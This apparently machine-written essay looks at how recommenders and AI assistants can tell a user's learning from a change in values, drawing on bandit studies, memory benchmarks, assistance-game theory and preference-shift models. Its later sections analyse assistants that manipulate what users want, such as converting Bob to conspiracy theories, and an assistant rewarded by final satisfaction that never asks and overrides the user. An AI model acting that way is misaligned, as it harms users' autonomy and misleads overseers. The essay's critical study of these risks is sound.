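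A *bandit* model describes a program that repeatedly chooses among options and sees a reward, such as a click or a rating, only for the one it chose. The program has to balance trying options whose rewards are uncertain against using those that have done well. In the standard version, each genre has a fixed average reward, so the program averages over any change that does occur.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reviews bandit models in which people tire of things. In some, the reward from a genre depends on how many times the program has shown it, so a viewer never regains the enjoyment lost through repetition. In others, the reward depends on the time since the last showing, so a break restores it. If the woman was just tired of thrillers, the first kind of model would represent this as a permanent loss of interest and the second as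 a temporary one.

The viewer can also be the learner. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, her true tastes are fixed, so her watching the documentaries would count as learning however long she continued.

### Testing whether enjoyment stays fixed

Liu and colleagues tested the standard bandit assumption on people they recruited online. Each participant read 50 comic strips, ten from each of five series, and rated them from 1 to 9. One group of 40 rotated through the series, while another group of 38 read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Everyone read the same strips, in the same order within each series, so if people's enjoyment of a series was fixed, the two groups should have given it about the same average rating.

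Rotation raised the average by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family comic. The differences for the other two series, 0.13 and 0.05, were not statistically significant.

A program that averages ratings without regard to order would therefore misjudge some of these series. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone's values changed in half an hour. People may have tired of ten similar strips in a row. Readers in the second group had already finished forty strips when they reached their last series, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that boredom may have affected the results.

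They also found that people who read comics every day rated all five series higher in the unmixed order, while lighter readers preferred rotation for all five. The two kinds of reader may tire at different rates, but the comparison of daily readers had only 17 people in one group and 16 in the other. Because the same people rated every series, a few generous raters in one group could have shifted all five differences together. The published confidence intervals were computed by resampling individual ratings rather than people, so they are probably too narrow.

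### Dropping interests that have expired

Once a service decides that an interest has ended, it should stop acting on that interest, but AI assistants with a memory of the user often fail to do this. One test in *PersonaMem-v3* measures whether an assistant's answers still rely on a short-term interest after it has expired. GPT-5.5 did best when it worked from a written summary of the user that it had revised over time. It scored about 80 percent and used the outdated interest in 26 percent of its answers. Mem0, a commercial product, instead retrieves stored facts similar to the question, so a question about hobbies can bring up a note that someone makes resin art after she has given it up. With Mem0, GPT-5.5 scored 57 percent and used the outdated interest in 51 percent of its answers.

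Agents that searched the full history scored about two-thirds and relied on the expired interest in 37 to 40 percent of answers. Evidently, they needed to judge whether the evidence still applied as well as find it.

Many of these interests expired because the person had finished something, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. Someone who has shipped her car no longer needs a shipping company, but her basic preferences may not have changed. The test is therefore more a measure of whether a system drops a derived preference in time than of whether it notices a change in values.

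The benchmark uses points to separate lasting interests from short-term ones. An explicit action, such as a like, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching to the end, counts as half a point. A lasting interest needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest needs three. If the woman liked three documentaries, they would count as a short-term interest but not a lasting one.

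The test draws on more than a million real actions over 30 days, but each of its 200 users combines about ten people with similar interests, and GPT-5.5 wrote the personas and conversations. Of the sustained interests that the researchers traced, 77 percent kept recurring, 13 percent faded and 8 percent grew. These figures are weak evidence of how often individuals' interests change, because an artificial user's interest may fade only because the data switches from one real person's actions to another's.

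### Forgetting only what has gone stale

A service also has to decide how much weight to give old evidence. A sliding window drops everything older than a cutoff, while discounting gives evidence less weight as it ages. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) argues that both methods waste information, because a viewer who moves from action films to romances may still care about good storytelling.

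Their program describes each pairing of a user and an option by a vector $g$, and keeps a matrix $C$ that records how uncertain it is in every direction. It chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\mu + \gamma\, \varepsilon \sqrt{g^\top C g}$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted reward, $\varepsilon$ is a running average of recent prediction errors for that user, and $\gamma$ sets how much the program explores. Each observation shrinks $C$. When the actual reward $r$ is further from the prediction than usual, the program also adds some uncertainty back:

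$$C \leftarrow C + \eta\,(r-\mu)^2\, g g^\top$$

This increases uncertainty only in the direction of the mistake, at a rate set by $\eta$. If the woman gives a thriller an unexpectedly low rating, the program's estimates become less certain for similar thrillers but not for unrelated qualities. When $s$ out of $d$ directions have changed and uncertainty was about equal in all $d$, forgetting uniformly adds $d/s$ times as much uncertainty as necessary, or about 25 times as much when 5 out of 128 have changed.

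To test the program, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used real ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models. They simulated changes in preference by reversing the ratings for half the people, so that each person's favorite reply became the lowest rated.

| Method | Average reward, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all uncertainty when average errors grow large | 0.621 |
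| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Discount all old evidence slightly | 0.614 |
| Keep learning, but always choose the current favorite | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Choose at random | 0.542 |
| Stop learning before the change | 0.541 |

When nobody's ratings were reversed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the current favorite scored 0.684, so its extra exploration cost almost nothing.

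These results are weaker evidence for selective forgetting than they seem. The researchers reversed every rating of the people affected, but the method is meant for people who change in only some respects. The scores in the table also come after ten passes through the same records. After the first pass, PEARL had no significant lead over always choosing the current favorite. When three-quarters of the people changed gradually over the first three passes, selective forgetting added only 0.002 to the final score.

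PEARL also doesn't distinguish a burst from a lasting change. It gives the latest error 70 percent of the weight in $\varepsilon$, so one odd evening can make it explore more. The forgetting step ran in about 40 percent of interactions. That may be acceptable if exploring has little downside, but an analyst shouldn't read each reaction as a change of interest.

### When the system controls the evidence

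So far the woman has had as many thrillers as documentaries to choose from. Suppose instead that the service is promoting documentaries, so every screen, including the first, offers nine documentaries and one thriller. If nothing about her is different, she is nine times as likely to pick the thriller as any one documentary, but with nine documentaries on the screen, she picks a documentary half the time.

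| | Chance that she picks a documentary | Probability after 3 documentaries | Probability after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests changed | 99% | 9% | 22% |
| She is in an exploratory burst | 95% | 40% | 77% |
| Nothing is different | 50% | 51% | 1% |

After three documentaries, the most likely explanation is now that nothing is different, and after ten, the probability of a change is 22 percent instead of 71. A service that ignored what it had shown her would reach the wrong conclusion, offer even fewer thrillers, and collect still weaker evidence. If it stopped offering thrillers altogether, she would pick a documentary under every explanation, so the service couldn't use her further choices to tell which one is right.

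She could refuse to pick anything, but that is hard to interpret. Nearly 64 percent of the actions behind *PersonaMem-v3* were skips, and the paper points out that a person may skip something because she is busy or distracted. It infers dislike only when someone repeatedly skips similar things in a short period.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy show how a program can get stuck recommending old favorites. They simulated ten users with the same ten options every time, then reversed everyone's preferences. A program that always chose its current favorite scored 0.711, worse than the 0.776 for choosing at random, because it kept offering the old favorites and learned little about the rest. PEARL scored 0.848. In the test with real ratings, always choosing the favorite did better than chance, probably because each round brought new replies, which gave the program some variety by accident.

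The service's recommendations may also change what she wants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting such effects before a company deploys a new recommender. They train a model on what past users saw and chose to infer how preferences change, then simulate the same users with the new system. For comparison, they simulate a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes "natural" shifts.

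They measure the difference by valuing what a user chose under the new system in two ways. If the documentaries she chose are worth 0.9 each by the preferences the system produced, but 0.4 by the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, the gap is 0.5 per film. In their simulation, a system trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed users' preferences toward a single point. A system that considered only the next choice did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

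Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their method also assumes a choice rule to infer preferences from choices, so it counts a user's discovery that she enjoys documentaries as a shift in preference. Random recommendations are also not neutral, because on a service that stocks mostly documentaries they would be mostly documentaries, and any taste that grew from them would count as natural.

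### Showing her thrillers again

One remedy is to fill some places on the screen at random. This can reveal changes the service isn't testing for. For example, the woman may have moved on to comedies, which it would otherwise never offer her. But if only one film in twenty is a thriller, random picks will rarely test whether she still likes thrillers, and most of them will suit her poorly.

Exploration may do little harm where most options are decent. In the comics experiment, one program picked a series at random a tenth of the time and otherwise chose the series with the highest average rating so far. Its 41 readers gave an average rating of 6.2, compared with 6.4 among the 74 people who chose for themselves. About 80 percent of each group said the strips had matched their preferences well. The difference in ratings is small enough to come from ordinary differences between people. The result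 may not carry over to films, though, because a bad film wastes far more time than a bad comic strip.

There is also no single best amount of randomness. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove a version of this for programs that give uncertain options a fixed bonus. A large bonus wastes choices on people whose interests are stable, and a small one slows recovery when interests change. This is a reason to explore more after surprises, as PEARL does.

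The other remedy is to offer an old favorite again, ideally after a burst of exploration would have ended. If the service offers equal numbers of thrillers and documentaries now, choosing another documentary multiplies the odds that the viewer's interests have changed, as opposed to a burst, by 1.3. If the service waits a month and any burst is over by then, a viewer who was only exploring will again pick documentaries 10 percent of the time, so the same choice multiplies the odds by nine. Starting from the 71 percent probability of a change reached after ten documentaries, choosing a documentary then would raise the probability to 96 percent, and choosing a thriller would lower it to about 22 percent.

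If the service waits, it may spend the month showing her the wrong things. It should also offer a thriller she hasn't seen, since she might refuse a familiar one only because she knows the ending. And a well-chosen thriller could revive a taste that had really faded, so the test would have changed what it was meant to measure.

She could also tell the service what she wants. *PersonaMem-v3* tests whether systems follow instructions, such as a request for less of some topic, when they rank posts up to a week later. The systems scored between 73 and 78 out of 100. It is better to ask her what she wants now than what she used to enjoy. In the comics experiment, people recognized at least 90 percent of the strips they had read, but most groups correctly remembered whether they had given a strip at least five points only about 70 percent of the time. Those who had read one series at a time were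 correct 58 percent of the time.

If she watches the new thriller, her rating can help separate learning from a change in values. If she has merely discovered documentaries, she should enjoy a good thriller as much as she used to, even though she now picks fewer of them, but her rating should fall if she no longer cares for suspense. Ratings also depend on what a person has just been watching, as the comics readers showed, so the service should compare her ratings of thrillers she watched after a similar mix of films.

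## Deciding how an assistant should respond to changing choices

An assistant often doesn't need to know why someone's choices changed. The streaming service, for example, should show its viewer more documentaries either way. But sometimes learning and value change call for different responses.

One such case is when learning is unfinished. Suppose a man asks his assistant to plan home-cooked dinners, then cooks two bad ones and starts ordering ready meals. If he is still learning to cook, he would think better of his own dinners with practice, and the assistant might do better to suggest an easier recipe. If he no longer cares about cooking, it should stop planning dinners.

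The cause also matters when the assistant relies on what a person did or said earlier. The man's old requests for recipes may no longer reflect what he wants. Alice's instruction to refuse her unhealthy food may still bind the assistant if she has stopped caring about her health, because she probably wrote it for that situation.

Finally, the assistant may have caused the change. If it taught the man that his oven runs hot, it gave him ordinary help. But if it spent weeks praising ready meals, his new taste for them is a weaker reason to order more.

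### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant whose user is still finding out what she likes. In each round, she requests an option, the assistant decides which one she gets, and only she sees the reward. The assistant has to infer the rewards from her requests.

The assistant's task is easy if the person already knows the best option and requests it more often than any other. The assistant can supply whatever she has requested most often so far, and its expected total loss will stay below a fixed limit however long the two interact.

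The same rule can trap a learner. Suppose the woman with the spreadsheet tries the short version of an answer, finds that it lacks the fix, and goes back to requesting the long one. If she later asks for the short version again, an assistant that assumes she already knows what she likes will treat that request as a slip and give her the long version, so she never finds out that the short version usually works. Chan and colleagues prove that if a learner always requests whatever has done best so far, this rule can leave her permanently stuck with a worse option.

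The assistant can fix this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps supplying every option occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping, and in the other rounds supplies the option she has requested most often. If she requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other, the share of rounds in which she gets a worse option shrinks toward zero.

A person who learns well alone can be harder to help than one who learns badly. Suppose café A serves good coffee 90 percent of the time and café B 50 percent, and a man returns to a café after a good coffee and switches after a bad one. On his own, he will keep going to B on one visit in six, because he leaves A whenever it serves him a bad coffee. But if he tells an assistant which café he wants each time, the assistant can work out from his requests whether each coffee was good and keep track of how often each café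 serves good coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that, with the right assistant, he can do as well as the best possible learner. Someone who judges each café by its average learns better on her own, but one bad coffee seldom changes her request, so the assistant finds out less.

More generally, suppose the assistant is to pick a wrong option out of $N$ with probability at most $f$. The person's requests must then carry at least

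$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. With eight options and an error rate of 10 percent, that is 1.7 bits.

Chan and colleagues also trained assistants for simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how much each assistant changed the person's total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained for this kind of learner | Assistant that assumes the person already knows the best option |
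|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might be good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring the learning was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. Using the wrong model of learning could also do harm. An assistant trained for the third kind of learner left the first kind 2.18 units worse off.

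This is good evidence that an assistant shouldn't mistake a learner for an expert, but it gives little guidance on how to model a real person. The researchers wrote the learning rules themselves and trained each assistant on them, but nobody knows a real user's rule. The rewards also never change, so the experiments don't test how an assistant should respond when a user's preferences do. If a user requests A 200 times and then always requests B, an assistant that supplies the most frequent request will keep supplying A for about 200 more rounds.

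### Helping someone whose preferences change

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference $\theta_t$ differ in every round. She always knows her current preference. The assistant sees what she does and responds, and both then see the reward.

They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the rewards $r_t$ that the pair received with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned:

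$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The rule $\pi_H$ turns her preference into an action, the rule $\pi_A$ turns her action into the assistant's response, and $\alpha$ is the share of the best possible total that the pair aims for. The benchmark still applies when her preferences change, because $\pi_H$ already specifies what she should do under each preference.

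Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods whose regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ when $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, so the shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient method can guarantee a share above 63 percent unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false.

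These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, which few people would do. They also require that her preferences don't react to what has happened in earlier rounds. For example, suppose she wants coffee, tea or juice and has only two buttons to press. She wants at least one of these drinks in no more than a third of the rounds, so in hindsight a code for the other two would have been right at least two-thirds of the time. If her preferences can react, then in the worst case she always wants the drink that the pair is most likely to get wrong, and they succeed at most half the time. They lose at least a sixth of a drink per round, however long they practice. (With five drinks and four buttons, they fall short even of the 63 percent benchmark.)

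Real people don't change their preferences to thwart an assistant, so it may still be able to help them. But the guarantees don't cover an assistant that changes what the person wants.

The first model covers a person who is learning about a reward that never changes, while the second covers a person whose reward changes but who never has to learn what it is. An assistant would need some idea of which case applied before using either method.

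### Judging an assistant that changes what someone wants

The changing rewards that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024 do allow for influence. They call their model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Alongside the family of rewards $R_\theta$, it has a rule for how the situation $s$ and the person's way of evaluating it, $\theta$, respond to the assistant's action $a$:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

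In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. By his original values, each day of conspiracy theories is worth −100 and each day without them 10. By a conspiracy theorist's values, they are worth 100 and −100. Over three days, the totals are:

| Values used to judge all three days | Do nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
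|---|---|---|
| His original values | 30 | −300 |
| A conspiracy theorist's values | −300 | 300 |
| The values he has at the start of each day | 30 | 100 |
| The values he ends up with | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximizes his satisfaction as he goes along will accept a loss of 100 on the first day to gain 100 on each later day. It would leave him alone if it planned only two days ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could have and find problems with all of them. Two more of their examples help show why. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate living as one. A reader enjoys the clickbait that a service recommends today, but it makes her lose trust in everything the service recommends later.

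| What the assistant maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward by the values the person has at each moment | It converts Bob if it plans at least three days ahead. |
| Reward by the person's final values | It converts Bob even if it plans only one day ahead. |
| Reward by the person's initial values | It pushes Derek into poetry. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. |
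| Reward by the values the person would have developed without the assistant | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't help people develop better values than they would have had anyway. |
| Reward by the values at each moment, without altering how those values develop | It can often do nothing at all. |
| Immediate reward only | It serves clickbait. |
| Reward by one set of values that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose the values, and serving them can still change the person. |
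| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to have | It can often do nothing at all. |

Better measurements of reward wouldn't settle which objective to use. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she is glad and wants more nudges. They give her exactly the same reward numbers as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, so they must be relying on something the numbers don't measure.

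How the assistant should respond could depend partly on whether the person learned something. In this model $\theta$ includes beliefs, so if Alice discovered that her diet was harmless, the model could record this as a new reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could instead judge outcomes as she would if her beliefs were correct. That would count her discovery as learning, but somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct.

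### Limiting how much influence an assistant has

Another approach is to allow some influence and limit the amount. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right), \qquad \sum_{t} \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max}$$

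Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, $B$ is a total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is a cap at each step. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. As written, though, it limits how far the person's preferences may be from the baseline at any time, so they could move the whole permitted distance in a day. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make someone love politics or hate it could use none of its budget.

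The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose a man's craving for alcohol would grow by one unit a month if nobody intervened. An assistant that kept the craving steady would use six units of its budget in three months, because the craving would be one unit from the baseline after the first month, two after the second and three after the third. An assistant that let the craving grow would use none. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails in cases such as addiction. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline for an AI tutor, but they leave the general choice open.

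Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences and requires the assistant not to worsen a person's factual errors. This helps distinguish learning from value change but doesn't fully separate them, because the preferences in $\theta_t$ include practical goals that depend on beliefs. If the assistant tells the butter buyer a fact about his heart and he comes to prefer margarine, the formula counts that as influence on his preferences. To avoid penalizing honest information, a designer would have to apply the budget only to basic preferences.

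### Calculating when to ask

An assistant that can't tell which explanation is right could ask the person. For the man who has started ordering ready meals, let $q$ be the probability that he is still learning to cook.

The assistant could keep planning dinners, on the prediction that he will enjoy cooking once he is better at it. Suppose this costs him 10 if his values have changed and nothing if he is learning. Ordering the ready meals costs him 4 if he is learning and nothing if his values have changed. Asking costs 1 either way, and for now we assume that it always reveals the truth. The expected costs are

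$$\text{keep planning: } 10(1-q), \qquad \text{order: } 4q, \qquad \text{ask: } 1$$

| Probability that he is learning | Keep planning dinners | Order ready meals | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | Order |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Keep planning |

Asking is better than ordering when $4q$ is more than 1, and better than planning when $10(1-q)$ is more than 1, so it is the best action when $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.9. If he couldn't be reached, the assistant should order the ready meals unless $q$ was above 0.71. At that probability, ordering and planning each have an expected loss of about 2.9, so asking is never worthwhile if the loss from asking is greater than this.

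The costs of 10 and 4 stand for two kinds of error. If the assistant keeps planning dinners for a man who no longer wants to cook, it treats a real change in his values as a mistake. He gets groceries he didn't want and has to argue with the assistant about what he cares about. If it orders ready meals for a man who is still learning, it treats a beginner's mistake as a settled preference. He loses the practice that would have changed his mind, and each meal he accepts looks like more evidence that he never wanted to cook.

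The second error may be less visible, because the person gets what he asked for and has no reason to complain. It can also do more harm. A trainee pilot who wants to skip emergency drills may be making a beginner's mistake that is far more harmful than an unwanted drill.

The assistant should ask about the user's values separately from his skill, for example by asking whether he would still rather order in if the dinners he cooked turned out well.

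Even then he may not know, or the assistant may misunderstand him. If it reaches the wrong conclusion 10 percent of the time whichever explanation is true, the expected cost of asking and then acting on the answer is

$$1 + 0.1 \times 4q + 0.1 \times 10(1-q) = 2 - 0.6q$$

Asking is then best only when $q$ is between about 0.43 and 0.85.

The assistant can also make a wrong guess less harmful by planning one easy dinner instead of a week of them, which might reduce the loss from 10 to 2. When $q$ is above 0.5, trying the dinner is then better than asking him, assuming the other losses stay the same and he always answers accurately. His reaction to the dinner might also reveal which explanation is right.

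### Letting someone else check the diagnosis

An assistant that influences a person shouldn't be the sole judge of whether he learned something or his values changed. Suppose its training rewards it for how satisfied he is in the end. If it keeps planning dinners until he becomes a keen cook, he will approve of what it did, even if he had sincerely given up cooking. Judged by his final values, the penalty for overriding him drops from 10 to zero, so the assistant's best policy is never to ask and always to keep planning.

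The assistant also influences some of the choices it uses as evidence, as a recommender system does when it controls what a viewer can pick. If the assistant plans only home-cooked dinners, he will probably eat a lot of them whether he is learning or his values are changing. The assistant could then cite those dinners as proof that he was learning all along.

It is better to ask Bob before the assistant tries to persuade him of anything, and to keep his answer where he and an independent reviewer can see it. Asking him afterward doesn't solve the problem, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say that he has learned the truth.

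The reviewer could also compare him with similar people whose assistants left them alone. If they stay with ready meals while he goes back to cooking, his assistant probably caused the change. To find out whether it taught him or changed what he cares about, the reviewer could give some of those people the same cooking lessons without the encouragement. If they go back to cooking too, he probably just needed to learn how.
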